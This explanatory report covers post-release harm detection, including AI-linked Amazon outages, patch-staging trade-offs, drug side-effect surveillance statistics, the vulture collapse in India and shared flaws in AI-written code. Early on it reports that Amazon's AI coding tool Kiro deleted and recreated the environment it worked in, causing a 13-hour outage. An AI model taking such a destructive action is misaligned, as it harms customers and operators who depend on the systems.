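The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for the meeting. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI. According to the newspaper, the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that the reference to AI-assisted changes was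 deleted from the note before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting an engineer's error spread so widely. It also denied introducing a new approval rule for engineers who use AI.

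The two accounts conflict over the approval rule but are easier to reconcile on the causes of the outages. Amazon's reply covers a few outages within one week, while the note reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. They also use different categories. An "AI-assisted change" could include code that an engineer wrote after asking a chatbot for advice, which would not count as an AI-designed intervention in the sense used here. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without Amazon's records of who or what wrote each change.

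The cause of a disruption at Amazon's cloud business is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to calculate their costs. Amazon attributed the disruption to a person's mistake in setting access permissions, GeekWire reported. Both accounts could be accurate, since a tool can delete a live system only if somebody has given it permission.

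Whatever AI's role, Amazon decided to slow some changes down. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems, with temporary practices that a senior executive called "controlled friction". If Amazon also introduced the approval rule, the rule would mainly help catch mistakes that an experienced engineer can recognise by reading the code. To catch the problem in Microsoft's July update, a reviewer would have had to foresee how the update would behave on a particular type of server under unusually heavy load.

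### Fixes that cannot wait

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a good reason to send some changes everywhere at once. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule or security fix protects nobody until it arrives. Publishing a fix can also increase the danger for those still waiting, because attackers can study it to find out which flaw it repairs. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that criminals now use AI to do this. A staged release of a security fix therefore lets attackers learn about the flaw while most machines still have it.

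AI is also finding flaws faster, which leaves organisations with more to fix. In autumn 2026 it helped researchers discover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP fixes.

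Installing many fixes at once is risky, no matter who finds the flaws. In September 2026, Microsoft released 974 security updates in its monthly batch. Harper (2026) reports in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* that the updates made some computers unstable and that Microsoft had to issue an emergency repair.

The agency's outage was one of several that month. Besides the Microsoft 365 failure, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an update interrupted some Apple services. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Clayton's explanation is evidence that rushed fixes can cause an outage,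 but it does not explain the other outages.

How long a company should hold back a fix depends on how often fixes are faulty and how quickly attackers strike. Suppose a million machines need a fix. One fix in 1,000 crashes every machine that installs it, and attackers break into one unfixed machine in 10,000 each day. Releasing every fix to all machines at once would cause an average of 1,000 crashes per fix. Testing each fix on a small group for a day first would prevent nearly all of those crashes if the fault appeared in that time, but it would allow about 100 break-ins. Waiting is then better unless a break-in does more than ten times as much damage as a crash, which it sometimes will.

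If attackers instead break into 1% of unfixed machines a day, a day's delay allows 10,000 break-ins, and immediate release looks much better. But an hour's delay allows only about 420, and an hour would have been more than enough to catch CrowdStrike's fault. Cloudflare's automated checks detected both of its outages about three minutes after the first errors, and the company has since concluded that near-instant release is "rarely necessary". For faults that act at once, speed and safety conflict less than they seem to, because running an update on a few hundred machines for a few minutes first can prevent most of the harm.

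Staging a release is harder when no single company controls the timing. On the day of the National Security Agency outage, US authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, after a company announced that it had found a bug with the help of AI. Each organisation can try such a fix on a few of its own machines first. But if thousands of them install it within a day or two of the same warning, a fault that takes a week to appear will be on most of their systems before any of them notices it.

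## Reports of suspected side effects after a drug is approved

Drugs are rarely released in stages the way software can be. Once a regulator approves a drug, doctors can usually prescribe it to anyone they think will benefit, including kinds of patients who were not in the trials. From then on, regulators rely on *pharmacovigilance*, the collection and analysis of safety data on medicines in general use. Much of it depends on *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients and drug companies tell a regulator about suspected side effects. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes these reports as still the main source of *signals* after approval, meaning hints of harm that investigators still have to confirm.

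Important problems often emerge late. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons (three drugs), gained a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or been the subject of an FDA safety communication. The first of these events came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

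Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, found such actions for a smaller share of drugs, 130 of the 560 (23%) approved from 2001 to 2019. The share may be lower partly because the newest drugs had only five years of follow-up. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after a 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers. But timing did not change significantly overall, and other changes over the same period could explain the faster early actions, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

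The share also depends on what counts as a safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted every new entry in the warnings section of a drug's label as one. By that measure, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence (69%) later had a safety action. All these studies record when the FDA acted, which can be long after the first patient was harmed. People designed almost all of the drugs in these studies.

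### From the clinic to the database

A 2024 FDA poster, *Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI*, includes a physician's report about a 60-year-old man who developed a rash and whose throat closed thirty minutes after he injected tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. He went to an emergency department, received steroids and an antihistamine, and recovered. The physician did not record his medical history or what other medicines he was taking.

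A doctor can send a report like this to the regulator or to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on. The reporter only needs to suspect that the drug caused the reaction. Coders then translate the description into standard terms, in this case "rash" and "pharyngeal swelling", so a computer can count similar cases.

American reports now go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched on 11 March 2026 to replace its older drug database, FAERS, and several others. The FDA had been handling about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. It used to publish them quarterly, but AEMS publishes them in real time. In Britain, anyone can report to the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs. The scheme also accepts reports about medical software and AI, according to NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme*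 (2026). Both countries share reports with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains it.

Regulators increasingly use AI to process reports of suspected side effects. An FDA program called InfoViP extracts a timeline from each report, looks for duplicates and picks out the reports with enough information to judge whether the drug was responsible (Eglovitch, 2024, *Official: FDA modernizing pharmacovigilance oversight with AI tools*). AEMS includes AI tools for digitising reports and redacting personal details, and the FDA says that Elsa, its language-model assistant for staff, can summarise the reports. The MHRA brought in AI during the COVID-19 pandemic to handle the volume of Yellow Card reports, according to its foreword to Sheikh's *Towards next-generation pharmacovigilance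 capabilities for the UK* (2026).

A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same case, so one injury can look like three. These duplicates are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues trained a machine-learning system to detect them in VigiBase. Depending on the test set, it found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates among drug reports, compared with 24% to 53% for an older method. But only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were true duplicates, so deleting one report from every flagged pair would remove many real cases.

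Summaries can also contain errors. For the 2024 poster, researchers asked Gemma 2B, a very small language model, to summarise the tirzepatide report. It wrote that the man had been admitted to hospital, which is more serious than the emergency department visit in the report. Today's models are far better, but a reviewer who reads only the summary still cannot spot such an error. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from an international council of medical organisations, says that AI is useful in this work only if people make the decisions.

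### A ratio of reports

Reports alone cannot give a drug's risk, because they do not show how many people took it. Analysts instead compare the share of a drug's reports that mention an event with the share for other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)],

where *a* is the number of the drug's reports that mention the event, *b* is the number that do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, against 2,000 of 1,000,000 reports for other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 to 15.5.

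Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, flag a drug-event pair if at least five reports mention both and the lower end of the interval is above 1. This rule flags 1.6 million pairs in FAERS, or 21% of the drug-event pairs reported there. Most of them are probably not side effects. For example, reports about insulin often mention high blood sugar because people who take insulin have diabetes.

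Small counts produce especially misleading ratios. If a new drug has only ten reports and one of them mentions liver failure, the ratio is 50 on the strength of a single patient. With millions of pairs to check, there will be many such coincidences. *Bayesian* versions of the ratio therefore start from the assumption that the true ratio is probably near one, since most drugs have nothing to do with most events, and depart from it only as far as the evidence justifies. A simple version, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses in logarithmic form, is

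(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5),

where *O* is the number of reports observed and *E* is the number expected if the drug's reports mentioned the event as often as reports in general do. When *E* is small, the added halves dominate and pull the result towards one. When *E* is large, they hardly matter.

| Reports that mention liver failure | Expected number | Simple ratio | Bayesian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
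| 1 of 10 | 0.02 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.02 | 150 | 6.7 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 |

A real harm can still stand out after three reports if almost none were expected.

### How the counts mislead

In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported to regulators. If the same share of every event went unreported for every drug, the ratio would not change, but signals would take longer to appear. In the earlier example of a product that gains 5,000 users a week and harms 1 in 10,000 of them, five cases occur in ten weeks. If doctors reported one case in ten, the regulator would wait a hundred weeks for five reports.

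Panajotovikj and Mestres point out that people are far less likely to report mild reactions, so deaths make up a much larger share of reports than of actual side effects. Many reports also lack basic facts such as the patient's age, which was missing from 44% of FAERS reports in 2018, up from 22% in 2002, according to FDA slides from 2025.

Publicity can create a signal where there is no extra risk. Suppose 2 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, which matches the 0.2% for other drugs. A newspaper then suggests that the drug damages the liver, and doctors become four times as likely to report liver failure in people taking it. Liver failure now appears in 8 of 1,006 reports, about four times the share for other drugs, which is enough to meet the rule that Panajotovikj and Mestres use. Lawsuits may have a similar effect. In VigiBase, the share of lawyers' reports that concern digestive-tract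 tumours has risen by 4.9 percentage points since 2015, possibly because of litigation over heartburn drugs.

One strong signal can also hide another, which analysts call *masking*. In the earlier example, a drug had 20 liver failures among 1,000 reports and a ratio of 10. If a different drug became notorious for liver failure and attracted 20,000 reports, 18,000 of which mentioned it, the share among all other drugs would rise from 0.2% to almost 2%, and the first drug's ratio would fall to 1.02. Once analysts know which drug is hiding the signal, they can recover the signal by leaving out that drug's reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres left out COVID-19 vaccines before calculating any ratios, partly because these accounted for 58% of all reports in the main US vaccine database.

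Reports of one side effect can mask another side effect of the same drug in much the same way. If patients report another 1,000 cases of nausea, the ratio for liver failure falls from 10 to 5, even though the number of liver failures hasn't changed.

To turn cases into a rate, investigators need an *exposure count*, the number of people who took the drug. Twenty liver failures would be alarming among 10,000 users, but among 10 million they might be fewer than would have occurred without the drug. Sales figures give a rough count of users, but the true number of cases remains unknown because cases are under-reported.

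Drugs with few users pose a different problem, because there are few cases to report. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first safety action, with a margin of error from about two to 28 times. They see this as a sign that harm is hard to detect with so few users.

### Why doctors noticed thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, many of whom had very short or missing limbs. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked the defects to the drug. CIOMS recounts that the disaster led the World Health Organization to set up its international monitoring programme in 1968.

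The birth defects caused by thalidomide were so unusual that a few cases were enough to make a doctor look for a cause, and the mothers had all taken the drug within the same few weeks of pregnancy. Even so, the drug had been on sale for four years before the link was found. Cases were scattered among clinics, and no one was collecting them. A modern reporting system would probably have brought them together much sooner.

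The same system could easily miss a drug that causes many more injuries of a familiar kind. Suppose a million people take a drug that raises their yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 to 11 per 1,000. The drug causes 1,000 extra heart attacks a year, but a doctor with 50 patients on it will see an average of 0.55 a year instead of 0.5. Each heart attack is likely to have another possible explanation, such as smoking or high blood pressure, so the doctor has little reason to suspect the drug. The painkiller rofecoxib did this kind of harm before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

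If doctors reported the same share of heart attacks whichever drug a patient took, the expected ratio would be only about 1.1. The confidence interval would exclude 1 only after about 420 reports of heart attacks among the drug's users. Even then, a slight change in doctors' reporting habits could have produced the same result.

Reports are also a poor way to find harms that appear only with wide adoption. Someone with an antibiotic-resistant infection may never have taken the drug whose use led to the resistance, so the doctor has no reason to report that drug. Delayed harms are easy to miss too, because a patient who develops cancer may not remember, or think to mention, a pill taken fifteen years earlier. In a group of very serious drug reactions that took years to be discovered, *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* found that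 the first scientific description appeared a median of 7.5 years after approval.

### What would differ for an AI-designed drug

A doctor who suspects an AI-designed drug of causing a side effect would fill in the same form as for any other drug, and analysts would calculate the same ratio. The likely difference is how easily reviewers would recognise an important signal. This is an inference from how the system works, since hardly any AI-designed drugs have been on sale long enough to test it.

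Reviewers have a list of harms to look for with zasocitinib, drawn from deucravacitinib and from regulators' warnings about JAK drugs. Rentosertib blocks a protein that no drug on the market was designed to block, so its reviewers would have a much shorter list. The proportional reporting ratio can flag an event that nobody expected, but when a simple rule flags a fifth of all drug-event pairs, reviewers have to choose which to investigate, and experience with similar drugs is one of their best guides. Any first drug of its kind has this disadvantage, even if chemists designed it without AI, so AI design makes the problem more common only if it leads companies to more unexplored targets.

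Rentosertib would also be hard to monitor because the patients who take it already have a deadly lung disease. Suppose 20,000 patients use it and it causes a fatal heart-rhythm disturbance in 1 in 2,000, the hypothetical risk that its phase 3 trial would probably miss. Ten patients would die from the disturbance, and if doctors report one death in ten, the regulator would receive only one report.

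AI might help by predicting which side effects to look for. In June 2026 the MHRA (2026) announced a programme to test whether AI can better predict the risks of medicines and detect effects that existing methods may miss. This may help less with AI-designed drugs, because their designers will often have used similar software to reject molecules with predictable problems. The remaining harms would tend to be ones the software cannot predict. Similarly, AI that sorts reports could give low priority to an injury unlike any in the past cases it learned from.

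Reviewers have a better chance of detecting a flaw that several drugs share. If five drugs from the same AI platform each have two reports of the same unusual injury, no single drug reaches the five-report threshold, but together they have ten reports. Reviewers can pool these reports only if they know that the drugs came from the same platform, and side-effect reports do not include that information.

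## Comparing exposed and unexposed people and places

Unlike side-effect reports, health records can show how many people took a drug and how often similar people suffer the same harm without it. A health insurer has dated records of every customer who collected the drug, including those who stayed well, and of many others who never took it.

Suppose 50,000 customers start a drug, and 15 of them go to hospital with liver failure within 90 days. Among 500,000 similar customers who don't take it, 50 go to hospital with liver failure over the same period. The rates are 3 and 1 per 10,000, so the drug seems to cause two extra cases for every 10,000 users. The comparison works even if none of the patients' doctors suspected the drug.

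Records can be incomplete or wrong. An insurer knows that a patient collected the pills but not whether the patient took them, and the diagnosis code a clinic enters for billing may be wrong.

### Sentinel and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The largest American system of this kind is Sentinel, which the FDA built after a 2007 law required it to monitor medicines actively instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* says Sentinel has run at full scale since 2016 and covers at least 100 million people, largely through insurance claims. Each insurer keeps its own records, runs the FDA's queries on them and returns the results.

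The FDA counts 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016. They contributed to 12 drug label changes, four safety communications and one product withdrawal. That is about one label change for every 65 analyses, though an analysis that finds no harm can also be useful.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the Vaccine Safety Datalink since 1990. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, it has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply electronic health records. Every week, researchers check whether particular conditions are more common after a new vaccine than in a comparison group. They choose the conditions in advance, so these weekly checks can miss a harm that nobody expected.

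Sentinel's future was unsettled in 2026. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) records a temporary contract in March for Harvard Pilgrim Health Care to keep supporting the system. According to the procurement site HigherGov, the FDA wanted to keep critical services running until it could award a long-term contract by competition. SamSearch's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) shows that the planned successor, Sentinel 3.0, was still in market research that month and would rely on a "data broker" for access to records.

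The Datalink may change as well. The National Academies' *CDC's Vaccine Safety Monitoring Office Performed Well During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) praises the CDC office responsible for vaccine safety but calls for steps to protect its independence. The trade publication Inside Health Policy reports that the FDA plans to overhaul the Datalink. AJMC (2026) describes a study that found unexplained pauses in updates to some CDC databases. Weekly monitoring of a new product requires new data, so even a short pause can delay a warning.

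### Checking every week without too many false alarms

Frequent checks find a harm sooner, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if researchers keep applying the usual 5% threshold as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 19% after ten checks and 32% after fifty.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a remedy in 2011, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*. It compares *c*, the number of cases observed so far, with *m*, the number that the background rate predicts. If the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the observed count is *e*^((1 − *R*)*m*) × *R*^*c* times as probable as it would be with a harmless product. Nobody knows *R*, so the test uses the value that makes the data most probable, which is *c*/*m*. Taking the logarithm gives the test's score:

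*c* ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*).

The score counts only when *c* is larger than *m*. If the background rate predicts two cases among a vaccine's recipients (*m* = 2) and eight occur (*c* = 8), the score is 8 × ln 4 − 6, or about 5.1. This means eight cases are about 160 times as likely if the vaccine quadruples the risk as if it is harmless.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) lists the thresholds from the 2011 paper alongside new ones. If researchers plan to stop when the expected number of cases reaches 20, the alarm threshold is 3.63, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% however often researchers check the data. The eight cases are well past this threshold, and seven would have been enough to raise the alarm.

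| Expected cases so far | Cases needed for an alarm with a single look | Cases needed with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |

Researchers who monitor continuously need somewhat more cases at any given point, but they don't have to wait until the end to look.

Under the 3.63 threshold, a single case can raise an alarm if fewer than 0.01 cases were expected by then. Kulldorff and Silva suggest waiting for at least three to six cases before raising an alarm. Requiring three lowers the threshold to 3.29 and raises the chance of detecting a doubled risk from 92% to 94%. It also slightly shortens the average time to detection, to the point where 6.6 cases would be expected without the product.

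How long it takes to detect a harm depends on how many people use the product. Suppose zasocitinib gains 400 American users a week, slightly more than its whole expected market would allow, and doubles a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If Sentinel covers three in ten of those users, it would raise an alarm after roughly a year and a half.

The test also needs an accurate background rate. If the true rate is 1.5 times the one researchers assumed, a harmless product will appear to raise the risk by half. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the chance of a false alarm is then 49% if monitoring continues to 20 expected cases, and 98% if it continues to 100. More data makes a false alarm more likely because it makes the test better at detecting the gap between the true and assumed rates, even though the product didn't cause that gap.

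### When users differ from non-users

Background rates are often wrong because of *confounding*, in which something other than the product makes users more or less likely than non-users to suffer the harm. Suppose a harmless painkiller is popular with people who have heart disease. Of 10,000 users, 6,000 have heart disease, compared with 2,000 of 10,000 non-users. In a year, 30 in 1,000 people with heart disease have a heart attack, compared with 5 in 1,000 people without it. The users will have 200 heart attacks and the non-users 100, so the painkiller will seem to double the risk.

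Researchers can remove this error by comparing users with non-users separately among people with and without heart disease. But they can do this only for factors in the records, and smoking, for example, is seldom recorded in insurance claims. A thesis by Leite (2018) identified 31 systems for near-real-time vaccine monitoring and found that only 75% of studies addressed confounding.

To reduce confounding from unrecorded differences, researchers can compare a drug's users with people taking another drug for the same disease, who are likely to be more similar to them than the general public is. They can also compare the same people at different times, for instance by counting seizures in the week after a vaccination and in other weeks. This removes confounding from differences between people that stay constant over time, but it works only if the harm comes soon after exposure. Researchers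 can also look at events that the product could not plausibly cause. If people who took a new vaccine have fewer broken legs than people who did not, the two groups probably differed from the start.

Rentosertib would be difficult to study this way, because doctors may choose a new drug for patients whose lung disease is getting worse on older ones. Its users could then die more often than other patients even if the drug helps them.

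### Where the first warning came from

Health records have usually been more useful for confirming suspected harms than for revealing new ones. The following cases involve products designed by people, but an AI-designed product could do harm in the same ways.

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo. That difference could easily have been chance. The first clear warning came from spontaneous reports. By July 1999, 11 months after licensing, the CDC had 15 of them and recommended postponing further doses (CIDRAP, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*).

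Fifteen reports did not prove an excess. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and roughly 51 in 100,000 infants have the obstruction each year without the vaccine, so about 15 cases would be expected in the week after a dose by chance alone. The sequential test would have raised no alarm if researchers had treated the reports as a complete count, but the true number of cases was probably higher because of under-reporting.

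Investigators then compared 429 infants with the obstruction to 1,763 without it. In the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, vaccinated infants had about 22 times the usual risk of obstruction. The study estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, and later estimates were closer to one in 9,474. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

The US health department has since proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries. The physician Jake Scott objects in an article for CIDRAP that this would increase recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. More reports could still help investigators find a harm early, but they would make comparisons with earlier years misleading.

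The first strong warning about the painkiller rofecoxib came from a randomised trial. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. By March 2000 its maker, Merck, had results from 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Of those on rofecoxib, 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective.

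David Graham, an FDA researcher, and colleagues later analysed the records of 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. They found that serious heart disease was 59% more likely with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug. The decisive evidence came from Merck's placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, which involved 2,586 people. There were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. The gap appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, more than five years after approval.

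Britain began using the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in January 2021. Within about ten weeks, doctors in several European countries had noticed patients with both blood clots and low platelet counts, an unusual combination because platelets help blood to clot. By 22 March, about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had 62 reports in its database of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 24 of clots in abdominal veins. On 7 April, the EMA concluded that the combination of clots and low platelets was a very rare side effect of the vaccine.

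Laboratory tests supported the link by finding antibodies in patients' blood that activated platelets. A comparison of national health registers also supported it. Among 281,264 vaccinated adults in Denmark and Norway, seven had clots in the brain's veins within four weeks, compared with about 0.3 expected from pre-pandemic rates. The sequential test's score for these numbers is about 15, and it would still be above 3.63 if the background rate were wrong by a factor of three.

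### The painkiller that killed India's vultures

Comparing users with non-users could not have revealed a harm that diclofenac, a common painkiller, caused in India. The drug also works in cattle, and farmers began using it widely in 1994, after a patent expired and cheap generics appeared. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated cattle developed kidney failure. Within a few years, India had lost over 95% of a vulture population that may once have exceeded 50 million.

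Vultures had been disposing of dead livestock, and a group could strip a cow's carcass in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in fields and dumps or ended up in rivers. Rats and feral dogs, which spread diseases including rabies, had more to eat.

Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimate how many people died as a result. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so they used maps of where the affected species lived. They classified about two-thirds of districts as highly suitable for vultures and compared them with the rest, using 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005. The method is called *difference-in-differences*, and its estimate is

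(*H*_after − *H*_before) − (*L*_after − *L*_before),

where *H* and *L* are the death rates in districts with high and low suitability. Subtracting each district's earlier rate removes lasting differences between districts, such as poverty. Subtracting the change in the low-suitability districts removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national epidemic.

From 2000 to 2005, the yearly death rate in the high-suitability districts was 0.48 per 1,000 people higher than it would otherwise have been (uncertainty range about 0.2 to 0.8). This increase equals 4.7% of the national death rate before the collapse. Frank and Sudarshan put the total at 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. Applying 0.48 per 1,000 to the whole sample would give about 206,000, so the published total presumably counts only people in districts where vultures had been common.

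The estimate assumes that death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel if the vultures had survived. Nobody can check this directly, but the rates did move in parallel from 1988 to 1993, before farmers widely used the drug. They diverged as the vultures disappeared and levelled off once hardly any were left. Sales of rabies vaccine rose, and faecal bacteria more than doubled in urban water samples. The numbers of hospitals and doctors followed similar trends in both groups.

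The official register missed about half of all deaths, so deaths would seem to rise in vulture districts if registration improved faster there. Frank and Sudarshan therefore allowed each state to have its own trend, which cut the estimate from 1.26 per 1,000 to 0.48. With the same state trends and a larger sample of 324 districts, many with incomplete records, the estimate fell to between 0.16 and 0.26 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The increase in towns remained clear. The loss of vultures seems likely to have killed many people, but the number is much less certain.

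However, the low-suitability districts also had some vultures and probably suffered some of the same harm, which biases the comparison toward understating the full effect.

No patient register could have shown these deaths. The drug was given to cattle, and it helped them. The people who died of rabies or dirty water may never have owned a cow, and nothing in their medical records would have pointed to a veterinary painkiller. Many Indians took diclofenac themselves, but they lived among the same carcasses as those who didn't, so comparing the two groups would have found no difference. Comparing treated and untreated patients can miss antibiotic resistance in the same way.

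The harm also did not require wide adoption. The zoologist Rhys Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that a lethal dose in fewer than one carcass in 100 was enough to explain the decline, because many vultures feed on each carcass. Ornithologists noticed the decline in 1996, researchers identified diclofenac as the cause in 2004, and the estimate of human deaths followed in 2024.

Frank and Sudarshan think that testing new chemicals on important species beforehand might have prevented the collapse. Such tests might also catch an AI-designed drug that poisons wildlife. They would have to be a separate requirement, because optimising a molecule for safety in people or cattle does not ensure that it is safe for birds.

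### Keeping a comparison group

The Indian study was possible because some districts had few vultures to begin with. If a harm affects every place equally, or everyone adopts a product at once, there may be no unexposed group to compare with.

The few people who don't adopt something may be a poor comparison group, even when there are enough of them for a statistical comparison. If 99% of the people in Sentinel took a drug, a million would still not be taking it. But people who refuse what almost everyone else accepts are likely to differ in other ways, such as their health, their beliefs or how often they see a doctor.

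Childhood vaccines raise this problem. Fierce Healthcare's *As public vaccine criticism quiets, RFK Jr. keeps safety inquiries running* reports that Kulldorff, who helped develop the sequential test, is leading a US government inquiry into whether vaccines contribute to chronic disease. Its subjects include an alleged link with autism. Researchers with good records can answer such questions even when few people are unvaccinated. In 2019 the epidemiologist Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, about 5% of whom had not received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. After adjusting for family history and other risk factors, they found no increase in autism among vaccinated children.

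Another solution is to stagger adoption across places, so that those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Suppose one region adopts an AI-designed antibiotic in 2027 and another in 2030. Once each region adopts it, resistant infections there rise by 1 per 10,000 people every year.

| Extra resistant infections per 10,000 people | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
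| First region, adopts in 2027 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second region, adopts in 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Between 2026 and 2029 the first region's rate rises by 3 and the second's stays the same, so comparing them correctly estimates the harm as 3. If researchers then study the second region's adoption by comparing 2029 with 2031, they estimate zero harm, because both regions' rates rise by 2. The first region is no longer a valid comparison because the harm there is still growing. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon analysed this problem in 2021. Researchers can avoid it by comparing adopters only with places that have not adopted yet.

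Places that adopt early may also differ from those that wait. A region might adopt a new antibiotic because resistance to the old ones is already rising there, which would make the new drug look worse than it is. Randomising the order in which regions adopt, as in a stepped-wedge trial, prevents this. If that is impossible, basing the order on something unrelated to the harm, such as when each region's existing supply contract expires, is better than letting regions choose.

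As in a stepped-wedge trial, the time between early and late adoption has to be longer than the harm takes to appear, and nobody knows how long an unforeseen harm will take. Stopping use in some places can create a comparison later, but only if people actually stop and the damage is reversible. India banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, but farmers kept using it, and the vultures have not recovered.

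A software company can often keep a comparison group cheaply by leaving a random 1% of its customers on the old version for several months. This could expose the payroll fault described earlier, which underpays part-time workers without crashing anything, because similar workers would be paid less on average under the new version. The company would still have to fix urgent security flaws in the old version.

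## Measurements of whether AI-written code shares the same flaws

A company that compares a new version of its software with the old one can miss a flaw that both contain. If one AI model wrote programs for a thousand companies, comparing the companies may not reveal a shared flaw either. Even a small correlation between failures can cause failures for many users at once, and researchers have recently begun to measure this correlation in AI-written code. Most of the evidence so far has concerned products that people designed, whereas these studies examine code that AI wrote, though mostly in experiments rather than in everyday use.

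Programs written by different people also fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote programs for the same missile-defence task. On 1,255 of a million random inputs, at least two programs failed, far more than if failures had been independent. Shared failures in AI-written code should therefore be compared with those in human-written code, rather than with the number expected by chance.

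How similar two programs look is also an unreliable measure of whether they share a flaw. It can miss two login pages that look nothing alike but both allow unlimited password guesses, and falsely flag two that have identical variable names but no flaw in common.

### Flaws that recur within one model

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs, most of them web applications of five types, such as online shops and blogs. They used two automatic scanners to look for security weaknesses and checked a sample of the findings by hand. In that sample, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine.

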